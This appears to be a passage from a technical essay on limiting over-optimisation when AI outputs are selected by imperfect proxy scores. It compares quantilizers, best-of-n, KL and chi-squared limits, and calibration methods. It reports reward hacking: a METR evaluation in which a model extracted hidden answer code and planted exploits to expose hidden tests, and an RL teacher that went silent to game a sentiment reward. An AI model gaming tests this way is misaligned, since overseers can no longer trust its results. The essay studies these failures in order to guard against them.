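One commenter replied that quantilizers were meant to be safer than systems that maximise a score without a generative model, not to make generative models safer. The commenter had in mind cases where the training distribution really is safe and success doesn't need much filtering, and suggested training a second model on the filtered outputs to avoid drawing so many samples each time.

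Both arguments hold up, and they are compatible. Suppose a base model succeeds 5% of the time and causes harm 0.01% of the time. With *q* = 0.1 and a good proxy, the success rate rises to 50%, while the chance of harm is at most 0.1%. The worst-case harm per success is the same as the base model's, as Jermyn argues. But a system that succeeds half the time is far more useful than one that succeeds 5% of the time, and a maximiser using the same proxy might cause the harm every time.

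The commenter also expects this statistical trade-off to matter less than flaws in the training distribution. That seems right, because a designer can calculate the effect of *q*, but *h* depends on what the model has learned.

### Why a copy of a safe person may not be safe

A model trained on a person's behaviour only approximates that person. *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* (Cohen, Bengio and colleagues, 2024) shows that staying close to the model does not guarantee staying close to the person.

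A model trained on 1,000 decisions by someone who would never delete a shared database might still give deletion a probability of 1 in 1,000, because that many decisions can't rule it out. By the usual measure, the model imitates the person very well, with a KL divergence from person to model of only about 0.001. But a quantilizer sampling from this model could delete the database once in 100 decisions with *q* = 0.1, and every time with *q* = 0.001. The 1/*q* limit holds relative to the model, but the probability ratio relative to the person is infinite because the person's probability of deletion is zero.

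The usual training objective makes this kind of error likely because it penalises a model heavily for ruling out something the person goes on to do, but only slightly for leaving a little probability on something the person never does. Selection can then amplify that probability.

Cohen and colleagues prove a stronger result for an idealised imitator that considers every computable rule for predicting behaviour and gives more weight to rules with shorter programs. Any rule that has predicted the person well can be modified by adding an instruction to start maximising reward once some particular event happens. If that event has never happened, the two rules have made identical predictions, so past data cannot favour one over the other. If the extra instruction takes Δ bits to write, the modified rule keeps at least 2<sup>−Δ</sup> times the weight of the original.

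The imitator must therefore assign some probability to a sudden switch to maximising reward, however safe the person it imitates is. A policy can make the switch with a KL divergence of only about Δ bits from the imitator. More training data helps extremely slowly, because simple events that have never happened before keep occurring. A quantilizer with *q* set to one in a million, the value the rare-success example needed, could select behaviour specified by an instruction of about 20 bits.

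No computer can run this imitator, so Cohen and colleagues also experimented with Mixtral-8x7B, an open model. They trained it by reinforcement learning to write a teacher's side of a conversation, while the original model wrote the student's side. The reward was a small sentiment classifier's score for how positive the student's replies were. They limited the KL divergence from the original model to 10 or 20 nats (units based on natural logarithms) over a whole 256-token conversation.

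With a budget of 20 nats, the teacher learned to say nothing. An empty reply from the student counted as neutral and scored 0.5 out of 1. Starting the silence used most of the budget, and continuing it used little more. With 10 nats, the teacher was silent only some of the time. In comparisons judged by GPT-3.5-turbo, the original model's teacher beat the 20-nat version 88.7% of the time and the 10-nat version 84.7% of the time.

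A budget of 10 nats allows behaviour with a base probability of 1 in 22,000 to happen every time. Cohen and colleagues doubt that even one real teaching conversation in 22,000 contains a teacher who repeatedly answers with silence. They didn't measure this in the training data, but if they are right, the trained model stayed within 10 nats of the imitator but moved further than that from the people it imitated.

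The experiment is better evidence against very strong selection than against mild selection. A quantilizer that picks whole conversations with *q* = 0.1 has a KL divergence of at most 2.3 nats from its base distribution, so it could make sustained silence at most ten times as common. The experiment also didn't test whether high-reward behaviour is usually simple, which the theory depends on.

The proposed remedy is a pessimistic imitator, which keeps a set of plausible models of the person and gives each action the lowest probability that any of them assigns. If three models give an action probabilities of 0.2, 0.1 and 0, the imitator gives it 0. The imitator's probabilities then usually add up to less than one, and with the remaining probability the system asks a person for help. As long as one model in the set is correct, the imitator is never more likely than the person to take a given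 action, so a limit relative to the imitator also holds relative to the person.

Nobody yet knows a practical way to build this imitator. Cohen and colleagues think that a group of separately trained models might be a step towards it, but they are reluctant to rely on such a group where a catastrophe is possible. *Consensus Sampling for Safer Generative AI* (2025) studies a similar situation, in which some models in a group are safe, the others could behave in any way, and the system may decline to answer. Its method requires sampling from every model and calculating how likely each one is to produce a given output. Language models allow both, but a designer can't use the method if a model is available only through a service that hides its probabilities.

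### Models that have already been selected on a proxy

Reinforcement learning for language models often includes a penalty for moving away from the starting model. *On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (2026) derives the best possible policy under such a penalty:

$$\pi^*(y)\;\propto\;\pi_0(y)\,\exp\!\left(\frac{R(y)}{\beta}\right).$$

Here π₀(*y*) is the starting model's probability for output *y*, *R*(*y*) is the training reward, and β is the strength of the penalty. *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (2022) had already derived the same formula by treating the starting model as a prior belief and the reward as evidence. Training only approximates this optimum, but the formula shows how much selection can happen before a quantilizer starts.

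Suppose one flawed output has a probability of one in a million under the starting model. The training reward mistakenly gives it 1 and gives all other outputs 0. With β = 0.1, the best policy produces the flawed output about 2.2% of the time. A quantilizer with *q* = 0.1 that samples from this policy can then return it 22% of the time, compared with at most 1 in 100,000 if it had sampled from the starting model. If the selection score has the same flaw as the training reward, the output will rank near the top, and the quantilizer is sure to keep it.

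By the same formula, an output that the reward correctly penalises by 1 becomes about 22,000 times rarer relative to the others. Further training therefore makes a base distribution safer where the reward penalises harm, but more dangerous where it doesn't.

Current models exploit their scores. In June 2026, METR (2026), an organisation that tests AI systems, tried to measure the time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on software tasks. A model's time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long it takes a skilled human, that the model completes half the time. METR detected a higher rate of cheating than in any public model it had tested with the same set-up. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that detailed the expected answer. In another, it put exploits in its intermediate submissions to reveal the hidden tests.

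| How METR treated cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| as failure | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| left out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| as success | over 270 hours | none stated |

METR considers none of these figures a robust measure of the model's abilities. It also notes that prompts and task wording can affect how often a model cheats. According to *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Sol sets a coding record* (Buntz, 2026), OpenAI also mentions instances of cheating on tasks in its documentation for the model.

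METR's post doesn't establish that reinforcement learning caused the cheating, but the rate of cheating matters more than its cause when choosing a base distribution. Random choice among the top outputs works well against rare flaws, and the cheating isn't rare. If a model passes the tests honestly in 6% of its attempts and by cheating in another 4%, a quantilizer that ranks attempts by test results and uses *q* = 0.1 will return a cheat 40% of the time.

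### Checks before selecting

The simplest check is to draw outputs from the distribution and count the harmful ones. If none of *n* independent draws are harmful, the true rate of harm could be as high as about 3/*n*, at 95% confidence. After 300 clean draws the rate could therefore be 1%, and a quantilizer with *q* = 0.1 could raise it to 10%. Showing at the same confidence that this quantilizer's chance of harm is below 1 in 10,000 would take about 300,000 clean draws. In the rare-success example, where *q* is one in a million, showing that the chance is below 1% would take about 300 million.

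Extrapolation can reduce the number of tests. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) estimate the probability that each prompt produces a harmful behaviour, then use the ten riskiest prompts in a small test to predict how risky the riskiest prompt in a much larger set would be. When they used 900 samples to forecast the risk at 90,000, 86% of their misuse forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true risk. For some harms, they could calculate the model's probability of writing a specific harmful answer without waiting for the behaviour to appear.

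These forecasts assume that later prompts come from the same distribution as the test prompts. In their tests of the riskiest prompt, Jones and colleagues underestimated the risk 34% of the time. A cautious designer would allow for such underestimates when setting *q*.

Risk also varies between prompts. *Calibrated Predictive Lower Bounds on Time-to-Unsafe-Sampling in LLMs* (2025) estimates, for each prompt, a number of draws that the model can probably make before its first unsafe output. If that number is 200 and the system is set to draw 1,000 candidates, the estimate covers only the first 200.

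The designer also needs to know whether the base distribution produces acceptable outputs often enough. *SAFER* (2025) draws a set number of candidates for each of a group of questions with known answers, counts how often none is acceptable, and calculates a cautious upper limit on that failure rate. It picks the smallest number of draws that keeps this limit below a chosen level. If even the maximum number of draws allowed isn't enough, the system declines to answer. In that case, a quantilizer would have few acceptable outputs to select from.

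For a model trained with reinforcement learning, it helps to compare its probabilities with those of the model it started from. Under the formula above, the outputs whose probability rose most had the highest training reward. Reading a sample of them can reveal what the reward overrated, even when the reward model is unavailable.

Finally, someone should read the outputs that score highest on the proxy and work out how they got their scores. Like METR, they can then calculate the success rate twice, counting exploits first as successes and then as failures. If the two rates differ a lot, the designer should fix the proxy or remove the exploits from the base distribution before choosing *q*.

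## Other selection rules and what each one limits

A quantilizer limits the probability ratio. Most language-model systems instead return the highest-scoring of *n* answers or train with a penalty on KL divergence, which is the average logarithm of that ratio. Some newer methods limit the *chi-squared divergence*, which is the average of the ratio itself over the selected outputs, minus one. A few very large ratios raise chi-squared divergence much more than they raise KL divergence.

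A limit on the ratio also limits the KL and chi-squared divergences. If no output becomes more than 10 times as likely, the KL divergence is at most log 10, or about 2.3, and the chi-squared divergence is at most 9. The reverse isn't true, because a rule can have a tiny KL divergence and still make one rare output millions of times as likely. The right limit therefore depends on what kind of errors the proxy makes.

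### Best-of-n compared with a quantilizer

Best-of-n also limits the ratio. An output can win only if it is among the *n* draws. If its base probability is *p*, the chance that it appears is at most *np*, so its probability can't rise by more than a factor of *n*. Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024), in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy*, give the exact probability of returning an output as *F*<sup>*n*</sup> − *G*<sup>*n*</sup>, where *F* is the share of base outputs that score no higher than it and *G* is the share that score lower. The slope of *x*<sup>*n*</sup> never exceeds *n* between 0 and 1, which leads to the same limit. The first argument also covers every other rule that draws *n* outputs and returns one of them.

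Best-of-10 therefore has the same guarantee on hidden costs as a quantilizer with *q* = 0.1. The two rules differ in other respects.

| | Best-of-10 | Quantilizer, *q* = 0.1 | Quantilizer, *q* = 0.246 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average proxy percentile | 0.909 | 0.95 | 0.877 |
| Largest probability ratio | 10 | 10 | 4.07 |
| KL divergence | 1.40 | 2.30 | 1.40 |
| Chi-squared divergence | 4.26 | 9 | 3.07 |
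| True reward in the one-per-cent example | 0.72 | 0.75 | 0.80 |

When the quantilizer and best-of-n have the same largest ratio, the quantilizer has the higher average percentile, as Taylor's optimality theorem implies, but it also moves further from the base distribution by the other two measures. Best-of-n multiplies the probability of an output at proxy percentile *u* (as a fraction) by *nu*<sup>*n*−1</sup>. For *n* = 10, this factor is 10 at the top, 3.9 at the 90th percentile and 0.02 at the median, whereas the quantilizer multiplies the probability of everything in the top tenth by 10.

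If the two rules have the same KL divergence instead, the order reverses. A quantilizer with *q* = 0.246 has the same KL divergence as best-of-10, but its average percentile is 0.877, compared with 0.909 for best-of-10. Best-of-n is very hard to beat by this measure. When the score is the proxy percentile, no rule with a KL divergence of 1.40 can average more than about 0.9095, and best-of-10 reaches 0.9091. This fits the experiments that Beirami and colleagues cite, in which best-of-n gave a better trade-off between win rate and KL divergence than reinforcement learning with a KL penalty.

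Their main result is that the usual formula for the KL divergence of best-of-n, log *n* − (*n* − 1)/*n*, is only an upper bound. Suppose a model has two equally likely answers, one scoring higher than the other. The KL divergence can never exceed log 2, or about 0.69, but the formula gives 3.6 at *n* = 100. The formula is accurate when the model is unlikely to produce the same output twice in *n* draws, which is normal for long answers. The chi-squared figure in the table comes from the formula (*n* − 1)²/(2*n* − 1). *Information Theoretic Guarantees For Policy Alignment In Large Language Models* (Mroueh, 2024) shows that this formula is also an upper bound in general.

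In the one-per-cent example, the expected true reward of best-of-n is

$$\frac{n}{n+1}\,0.99^{\,n+1}-\left(1-0.99^{\,n}\right).$$

This peaks at about 0.74 for *n* = 6, drops below the base distribution's 0.48 at *n* = 28, and reaches −0.28 at *n* = 100. The best quantilizer, with *q* = 0.2, gets 0.80. Best-of-5 has the same largest ratio as that quantilizer, and both return a flawed output about 5% of the time, but best-of-5 has an average proxy-reward percentile of only 0.83, compared with 0.90 for the quantilizer.

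That comparison depends on the flaw being at the very top. Suppose the outputs worth −1 lie between the 90th and 91st percentiles instead. Best-of-10 then returns one 4% of the time, compared with 10% for the quantilizer with *q* = 0.1, and has an expected true reward of 0.83, compared with the quantilizer's 0.76. The quantilizer's advantage is in the worst case, so a designer with good reason to think the errors lie below the very top should prefer best-of-10.

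### The error that each distance controls

Taylor's inequality links the largest ratio to the average hidden cost. Chi-squared divergence has a similar link to the average squared error. Let *D* be the base distribution, *S* the distribution after selection, *w*(*x*) = *S*(*x*)/*D*(*x*) the probability ratio, and *e*(*x*) the proxy reward minus the true reward. The Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, which bounds the average of a product by the root mean squares of its factors, gives

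$$\mathbb{E}_S|e|=\mathbb{E}_D\big[w\,|e|\big]\;\le\;\sqrt{\mathbb{E}_D[w^2]}\;\sqrt{\mathbb{E}_D[e^2]}=\sqrt{1+\chi^2}\;\sqrt{\mathbb{E}_D[e^2]}.$$

The last step holds because averaging *w*² over the base distribution equals averaging *w* over the selected outputs. By definition, that average is one plus the chi-squared divergence. For best-of-10, the average error after selection is therefore at most √5.26, or about 2.3, times the root-mean-square error before selection. For a quantilizer with *q* = 0.1, the factor is √10, or about 3.2.

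This is useful in practice because a developer can measure the squared error by comparing the proxy with trusted judgements of a sample of ordinary outputs. Training a reward model on such outputs also tends to reduce the error.

The largest ratio gives a tighter limit than the chi-squared divergence when errors are rare, and a looser one when they are common. Suppose the proxy is wrong by 1 on a share *p* of base outputs and right on the rest. For best-of-10, the limit from the largest ratio is 10*p*, and the limit from the chi-squared divergence is 2.3√*p*. The two limits are equal at *p* = 0.053. If the proxy errs on 1% of outputs, the ratio limits the error to 0.10 and the divergence to 0.23. At 25%, the limits are 2.5 and 1.15, and neither is much use because the error can't exceed 1.

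KL divergence gives a limit only when extreme errors are exponentially rare. For any positive number *s*, Jensen's inequality gives

$$\mathbb{E}_S[e]\;\le\;\frac{\mathrm{KL}+\log \mathbb{E}_D\!\left[\exp(s\,e)\right]}{s}.$$

If the error under the base distribution is normal, with mean 0 and standard deviation σ, the logarithm equals *s*²σ²/2. The best *s* then gives a limit of σ√(2 KL). Mroueh proves the same bound for the gain in any reward whose tails are no heavier than a normal distribution's, which explains why experiments often find that reward grows with the square root of KL divergence. In the earlier example of choosing the best of 100 with standard normal noise, the KL divergence is about 3.6, so the limit on the average error is 2.7. The actual average error is 1.77.

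The inequality holds even when the error depends on the true reward. But if the error is heavy-tailed, the average of exp(*se*) is infinite for every positive *s*, so the inequality gives no finite limit.

For each distance, one rule gets the most proxy reward within a given limit. For the largest ratio, it is the quantilizer. For KL divergence, it is exponential weighting, the previous section's formula for reinforcement learning with a KL penalty. For chi-squared divergence, it is linear weighting, in which an output's probability ratio is zero below a cutoff score and rises linearly above it. The table compares these rules and best-of-9 when the proxy reward is the proxy percentile and every rule averages 0.90.

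| Rule | Largest ratio | KL divergence | Chi-squared divergence | True reward in the one-per-cent example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quantilizer, *q* = 0.2 | 5 | 1.61 | 4.00 | 0.80 |
| Linear weighting above the 70th percentile | 6.7 | 1.40 | 3.44 | 0.77 |
| Best-of-9 | 9 | 1.31 | 3.76 | 0.73 |
| Exponential weighting, temperature 0.1 | 10 | 1.30 | 4.00 | 0.71 |

The true reward falls as the largest ratio rises, because all the flawed outputs are at the top of the ranking, where each rule has its largest ratio. Judging the four rules by KL divergence, the measure people usually report, would exactly reverse their order of merit.

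### Why KL penalties fail under heavy-tailed error

Kwa and colleagues prove that a KL penalty may not prevent over-optimisation when the proxy's errors are heavy-tailed. They construct a policy with a huge average proxy reward, almost no KL divergence from the base distribution, and a true reward no better than that distribution's.

The construction makes outputs that score above a very high threshold *t* slightly more common. Suppose these outputs make up 1/*t*² of the base distribution and their average score is 2*t*. The table shows two ways to add 20 to the average proxy reward.

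| Outputs made more common | Base probability | New probability | Added proxy reward | KL divergence | Chi-squared divergence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scores above 1,000 | 1 in a million | 1 in 100 | 20 | 0.08 | 100 |
| Scores above 1 million | 1 in a trillion | 1 in 100,000 | 20 | 0.00015 | 100 |

The same gain in proxy reward requires less KL divergence when it comes from outputs further into the tail. These outputs score higher, so they need to appear less often, and their greater initial rarity adds little to the KL divergence because it enters through a logarithm. In the second row, 99,999 outputs in 100,000 are the same as before. The proxy reward has risen by 20, but the true reward has barely changed unless the rare outputs are enormously valuable.

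This doesn't work with normally distributed errors, because extreme scores become rare much faster than they become large. At a KL divergence of 0.00015, the average error is then at most 0.017 standard deviations. A chi-squared limit well below 100 would rule out both rows of the table. So would a limit on the ratio, since the second row makes some outputs 10 million times more likely.

This proves that bad policies exist, but training may not find them. Kwa and colleagues say that the result depends on how training proceeds, and that with an ordinary KL penalty the proxy reward and the KL divergence will more likely both keep growing. They are more worried about systems that hold the KL divergence at a fixed value. Once such a system exploits errors some of the time, it can raise its average score by making the exploits more extreme, and keep the KL divergence fixed by letting its other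 answers get worse. They sketch this last argument but do not prove it.

If the error and the true reward are independent and light-tailed, and the true reward has no upper limit, then gradually relaxing the KL penalty provably raises the true reward without limit.

Current reward models may be closer to the reassuring case. Besides sampling scores, Kwa and colleagues searched for token strings that the Starling 7B reward model overrates. The best string they found scored 2.24, against an average of 0.33 for a chat model's ordinary answers. Using it 1% of the time would add about 0.02 to the average score and require 13 nats of KL divergence, a very small gain for that much divergence. They didn't search all possible strings, so a more overrated one could exist. Mroueh notes that most reward models end in a linear layer, so their scores have no built-in limit. A developer can remove this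 particular danger by bounding the score.

### Soft best-of-n and regularised best-of-n

With best-of-n, a single number sets both the computing cost and the strength of selection. *Soft best-of-n* separates them. As *Soft Best-of-n Sampling for Model Alignment* (2025) defines it, the rule has three steps:

1. Draw *n* outputs from the base distribution.
2. Give each output a weight of exp(*r*/λ), where *r* is its proxy reward and λ is a temperature.
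3. Return one output at random, with probability proportional to its weight.

Suppose three draws score 0.2, 0.6 and 0.9. The rule returns them 2%, 18% and 80% of the time at λ = 0.2, and 22%, 33% and 45% of the time at λ = 1. As λ approaches 0 the rule becomes best-of-n, and as λ grows it becomes sampling from the base distribution.

As *n* increases at a fixed temperature, the rule approaches exponential weighting of the whole base distribution. It therefore reproduces the ideal result of reinforcement learning with a KL penalty without any training. For scores between 0 and 1, the KL divergence from that ideal to soft best-of-n is at most

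$$\frac{1}{n}\,\sinh^2\!\left(\frac{1}{2\lambda}\right),$$

and the paper proves that no general bound can shrink faster than 1/*n*. With 100 draws, the bound is 0.014 at λ = 0.5 and 0.37 at λ = 0.2. At λ = 0.1 it is 55, which guarantees nothing useful, and getting it down to 0.1 would take about 55,000 draws. Strong selection by this route is expensive.

Soft best-of-n, like any rule that returns one of *n* draws, can't make an output more than *n* times as likely as it is in a single draw. If scores lie between 0 and 1, the paper's formula for the output probabilities also implies a limit of exp(1/λ), which doesn't grow with *n* and which best-of-n lacks. At λ = 0.5, this limit is 7.4 whether the system draws 100 outputs or a million. The convergence results concern only the proxy reward, showing that soft best-of-n approaches the exponential distribution. Whether that distribution is a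 good target depends on the proxy's errors.

*Regularised best-of-n*, which Jinnai and colleagues proposed in 2024, also draws *n* outputs but subtracts a penalty from each score and returns the highest total. Ichihara, Jinnai and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluation of Best-of-N Sampling Strategies for Language Model Alignment*, analyse two versions. The KL version chooses the output that maximises

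$$R(y)+\beta\log \pi_0(y),$$

where *R*(*y*) is the proxy reward, π₀(*y*) is the model's own probability for the output, and β sets the strength of the penalty. An answer with a high score but a tiny probability can then lose to a more ordinary one. For text this has an awkward side effect. Each extra token lowers an answer's total probability, so the penalty also favours short answers.

The other version penalises an answer for differing from the other candidates. It converts each answer into a vector that represents its meaning, then lowers the answer's score by β times its average distance from the others. If nine of ten answers agree and the tenth has the top score, the tenth is chosen only if its lead is larger than its extra penalty. This protects against strange answers that the proxy overrates, but it also penalises a correct answer that the model rarely finds.

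Both versions always return the answer with the highest total. Ichihara and colleagues also define stochastic versions, which draw at random from the distribution that best balances score and penalty, and the theory applies to these. For the KL penalty that distribution is exponential weighting again, and it maximises the worst-case true reward over every error *e* that satisfies

$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi_0}\!\left[\exp\!\left(\frac{e(y)}{\beta}\right)\right]\le 1.$$

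With a penalty of β = 0.1, this condition allows the proxy to overrate an output by 1 only if the output's base probability is below about 1 in 22,000. In the one-per-cent example, the proxy overrates 1% of outputs by about 2, so β would have to be at least 0.43 to satisfy the condition. At β = 0.43, the weighting is so mild that the average proxy percentile is only about 0.67.

Ichihara and colleagues tested the methods on two sets of assistant prompts, AlpacaFarm and Anthropic's hh-rlhf, and report that their stochastic rules outperformed many existing ones. A much simpler variant that uses answer length as the regulariser did as well or better, so the gains may not come from the theory. Reward models often overrate long answers, and a penalty that happens to track length may help for that reason alone.

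### Limiting chi-squared divergence

In *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, Huang, Block and colleagues (2025) ask how much true reward a method must lose when the only information about the proxy is its average squared error ε² on base outputs. They compare each method with a better policy the designer would like to match. The *coverage* of that policy, *C*, is the ratio of its probability to the base model's, averaged over the policy's own outputs. This equals one plus the policy's chi-squared divergence from the base distribution. If the better policy gives only correct answers and the base model is correct 5% of the time, *C* is 20.

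They prove that no method can guarantee a loss smaller than a quarter of √(*C*ε²). With *C* = 20 and a root-mean-square error of 0.02, that unavoidable loss is about 0.022. For best-of-n, the loss is at most roughly

$$\frac{C}{n}+\sqrt{n\,\varepsilon^2},$$

leaving out constants and logarithms. The left-hand term shrinks as more draws make it likelier that a good answer is among them. The right-hand term grows because more draws also bring in more of the outputs that the proxy badly overrates. It has the same form as the Cauchy–Schwarz limit, since one plus the chi-squared divergence of best-of-n is about *n*/2 for large *n*. Huang and colleagues also construct problems in which best-of-n really does lose that much.

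Even with the ideal *n*, the guaranteed loss of best-of-n shrinks more slowly than the lower limit as the proxy improves. If a better reward model reduces the root-mean-square error by a factor of 100, the lower limit also falls by a factor of 100, but the guaranteed loss falls by a factor of only about 22.

Their alternative, which they call inference-time pessimism, reaches the lower limit apart from a constant factor. It uses linear weighting:

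1. Draw *N* outputs and score them.
2. Give each output a weight of (*r* − *c*)/β, or zero if that is negative, and choose the cutoff *c* so that the weights average 1.
3. Go through the outputs in turn and accept each with probability equal to its weight divided by the largest weight any score could have.
4. Return the first output accepted. If there is none, return one more draw from the base distribution.

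When the proxy reward is an output's proxy percentile, β = 0.045 puts the cutoff at the 70th percentile. An output at the 85th percentile becomes 3.3 times as likely, and one at the top becomes 6.7 times as likely. This is the linear rule in the table of four rules above.

The number β sets how hard the method selects, and *N* only sets how closely it approximates the ideal weights. For a fixed β, the guarantee therefore holds for every sufficiently large *N*, while the guarantee for best-of-n gets worse and worse. The true reward can still fall as *N* grows if it starts out above the guaranteed level, but it can't fall below that level. Linear weighting is also cheap. If the largest possible score is 10 times β, the method needs a number of draws on the order of 10, and simulating exponential weighting by the same accept-or-reject procedure takes about 22,000. (The paper defines chi-squared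 divergence as half the quantity used here, which changes β but not the method.)

Huang and colleagues tested the method with small open models on school mathematics, competition mathematics, and multiple-choice questions in mathematics and chemistry. With Phi-3-Mini and the weakest of four reward models, best-of-8,192 lowered accuracy on the school problems by 5.6% relative to the base model. Linear weighting raised it by 0.9%, within the margin of error. With the strongest reward model, best-of-8,192 raised accuracy by 13.1% and linear weighting raised it by 12.4%.

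Across the three tasks and four reward models, linear weighting had the higher average in 8 of 12 comparisons, though many of the differences weren't statistically significant. The comparison also favoured linear weighting, because the experimenters picked the best β for each case but kept best-of-n at 8,192 draws, which makes over-optimisation more likely. The experiments therefore support the claim that linear weighting is safer when *n* is far too large, but they are much weaker evidence that it beats best-of-n with a well-chosen *n*. Huang and colleagues suggest the differences are small because, according to their theory, best-of-n should be near-optimal when answers are simply right or wrong.

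### Changing the rule for each prompt

According to *Best-of-Tails* (Hsu, Lei and Chen, 2026), exponential weighting suits some prompts and linear weighting suits others. The paper's method, also called Best-of-Tails, picks a point between the two for each prompt, based on how the proxy scores bunch near the maximum.

It scales the scores to lie between 0 and 1 and measures how far each of the top *K* falls short of 1. It then compares those gaps with the gap of the next output down:

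$$\hat\kappa=\frac{1}{K}\sum_{i=1}^{K}\log\frac{1-r_{(K+1)}}{1-r_{(i)}},\qquad \alpha=1+\frac{\hat\kappa}{\hat\kappa+\kappa_0}.$$

Here *r*<sub>(*i*)</sub> is the *i*-th highest score and κ₀ is a reference value, which in most of the experiments was the median over all prompts. Each output gets a weight of [1 + (α − 1)*r*/λ]<sup>1/(α−1)</sup>, and the method draws one output with probability proportional to its weight. The weighting is exponential when α is close to 1 and linear when α = 2.

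Suppose *K* = 2, κ₀ = 0.1, and the third-best output falls short by 0.2. If the top two fall short by 0.05 and 0.1, the estimate is about 1.04 and α is 1.91, which is nearly linear. If they fall short by 0.18 and 0.19, the estimate is about 0.08 and α is 1.44.

Hsu and colleagues call the case with many near-maximal scores "heavy-tailed", whereas Kwa and colleagues use the term for errors that are rare, enormous and impossible on a bounded scale. Hsu and colleagues reason that when many outputs score near the top, strong weighting mostly selects for small differences that the proxy gets wrong, and that when high scores are rare, mild weighting would hardly ever pick a high-scoring output.

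The Best-of-Tails experiments used three open models of 2 to 7 billion parameters, four reward models and up to 1,024 draws. As the number of draws grew, the true reward of best-of-n and soft best-of-n typically rose and then fell. Linear weighting levelled off early, while Best-of-Tails reached a higher true reward than linear weighting and avoided the later fall. The pattern was similar on AlpacaFarm, where a second reward model supplied the true reward.

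These results are hard to interpret because the linear rule in their paper has no cutoff, so an output's weight is proportional to its score. With evenly spread scores, that rule can at most double an output's probability, and the average percentile of the outputs it selects never exceeds 0.67, however many it draws. The method of Huang and colleagues has a cutoff and can favour high-scoring outputs much more strongly. If the experiments used the version without a cutoff, its early levelling-off is weak evidence about chi-squared limits in general.

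A more basic difficulty is that the estimate depends only on proxy scores, which don't show whether the high-scoring outputs are any good. In the one-per-cent example, the scores are evenly spread and κ is 1. It would still be 1 if the top 1% were the best outputs, so Best-of-Tails would select equally hard in both cases. The approach can help only where bunched scores tend to be unreliable, which a developer would have to check on prompts with trusted judgements. Hsu and colleagues acknowledge that the estimate is noisy with fewer than 50 draws, that the formula for α is a heuristic, and that the method can go wrong when scores have several separate peaks.

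### Accepting anything above a threshold

A satisficing system that picks at random among the outputs above its threshold, in proportion to their base probabilities, behaves like a quantilizer whose *q* changes from prompt to prompt. On an easy prompt where 40% of outputs clear the threshold, no output becomes more than 2.5 times as likely as before. On a hard prompt where 1 in 10,000 clears it, an output can become 10,000 times as likely. A threshold therefore selects most strongly on the prompts the model finds most difficult, which may well be those where a high score is least trustworthy.

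*Bounded Rationality for LLMs* (2025) uses thresholds differently. Its method, SITAlign, maximises one proxy reward, such as helpfulness, and requires others, such as harmlessness, only to reach a set level on average, because improving some qualities further stops mattering once they are good enough. To test this, the researchers generated 20 answers to each prompt in a safety dataset, scored them with a harmlessness model on a scale from −36 to 0, and asked GPT-4 which were harmless. GPT-4 judged more than 90% of the answers that scored −12 or higher to be harmless.

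SITAlign builds an answer one token at a time. For each of ten candidate tokens, it estimates the rewards that the finished answer would get. It then calculates how much weight each secondary reward needs to meet its threshold, and picks a token by exponentially weighting the combined rewards. Because each threshold applies to an average, individual answers can fall below it.

With a harmlessness threshold, SITAlign had a 22.3% higher win-or-tie rate for helpfulness, as judged by GPT-4, than a method that maximises a weighted sum of the helpfulness and harmlessness rewards. The weighted-sum method did better on harmlessness. Raising the threshold improved harmlessness slightly at first, then had no further effect on it, while helpfulness fell.

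The paper's conclusion leaves open whether satisficing reduces over-optimisation. There is reason to doubt that it does, because SITAlign still maximises its main reward, and a threshold on harmlessness does not correct errors in the helpfulness score. The 90% figure also comes from answers not selected for helpfulness. Suppose 10% of the answers above the threshold are harmful and these score highest on helpfulness, as detailed replies to dangerous questions might. Best-of-10 among answers above the threshold would then return a harmful one 65% of the time.

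### Matching the rule to a known error

| What the designer knows about the proxy's errors | Suitable rule |
|---|---|
| They are roughly normal and independent of the true reward | best-of-n, with as many draws as the budget allows |
| They may depend on the output, but extreme ones are exponentially rare | soft best-of-n, or training with a KL penalty |
| Their average square on ordinary outputs is small | linear weighting |
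| They hide rare and possibly severe costs, in unknown places | a quantilizer |
| A few outputs get enormous scores | a bounded score or a ranking, then a quantilizer |
| A secondary requirement has a reliable pass mark | a threshold on that requirement, with limited selection on the main score |

Each rule's strength still has to be set, and a poor setting can matter more than the choice of rule. In the one-per-cent example, best-of-n gets 0.74 at its best setting, while a quantilizer with *q* = 0.02 gets −0.01.

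The ranking in the fifth row works because it ignores how large a score is. An output that scores a million may rank just above one that scores 11. The drawback is that ranking also ignores size when a large score reflects real value. Kwa and colleagues warn that bounding a score can cause unintended behaviour if the true reward is heavy-tailed. For example, an investor who earns most of a decade's profit from three trades would lose a lot by considering only their rank.

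A designer can also combine limits. One who has measured the average squared error but also worries about rare disasters can draw 20 outputs and return one at random using linear weights. The weights keep the chi-squared divergence low, and because the output must be one of the 20, no disaster can become more than 20 times as likely as under the base distribution.

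## Setting how hard to select

Every rule in the previous section has a setting for its strength, such as *n* for best-of-n, *q* for a quantilizer or the temperature for soft best-of-n. The best value depends on the actual quality of the outputs at each level of the proxy's ranking. A few hundred trustworthy judgements are enough to estimate this, and the same judgements work for any rule that selects by rank. Proxy scores are not a substitute, because their average keeps rising as selection gets stronger, whether or not the outputs improve.

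### The calibration procedure

1. Collect prompts like those the system will face, and set some aside for a final check.
2. For each of the other prompts, draw a pool of outputs several times larger than the largest *n* under consideration.
3. Score the pool with the proxy, and convert each score to a percentile among the outputs for the same prompt.
4. Divide the percentiles into bands, with the narrowest bands at the top.
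5. Get independent judgements of a random sample of outputs from each band.
6. Average the judgements in each band to estimate how true reward varies with percentile.
7. For each strength, multiply each band's average by the share of the rule's choices that fall in that band, and add up the results.
8. Pick the strength with the highest total, and test it on the prompts set aside.

Step 7 is pure arithmetic. For a band between percentiles *a* and *b*, best-of-n makes a share *b*<sup>*n*</sup> − *a*<sup>*n*</sup> of its choices there. For a quantilizer, the share is the part of the band inside the top fraction *q*, divided by *q*. For soft best-of-n with many draws, using percentiles as scores and a temperature of λ, it is

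$$\frac{e^{b/\lambda}-e^{a/\lambda}}{e^{1/\lambda}-1}.$$

The table applies this to the one-per-cent example, assuming that the judges measure each band's average exactly.

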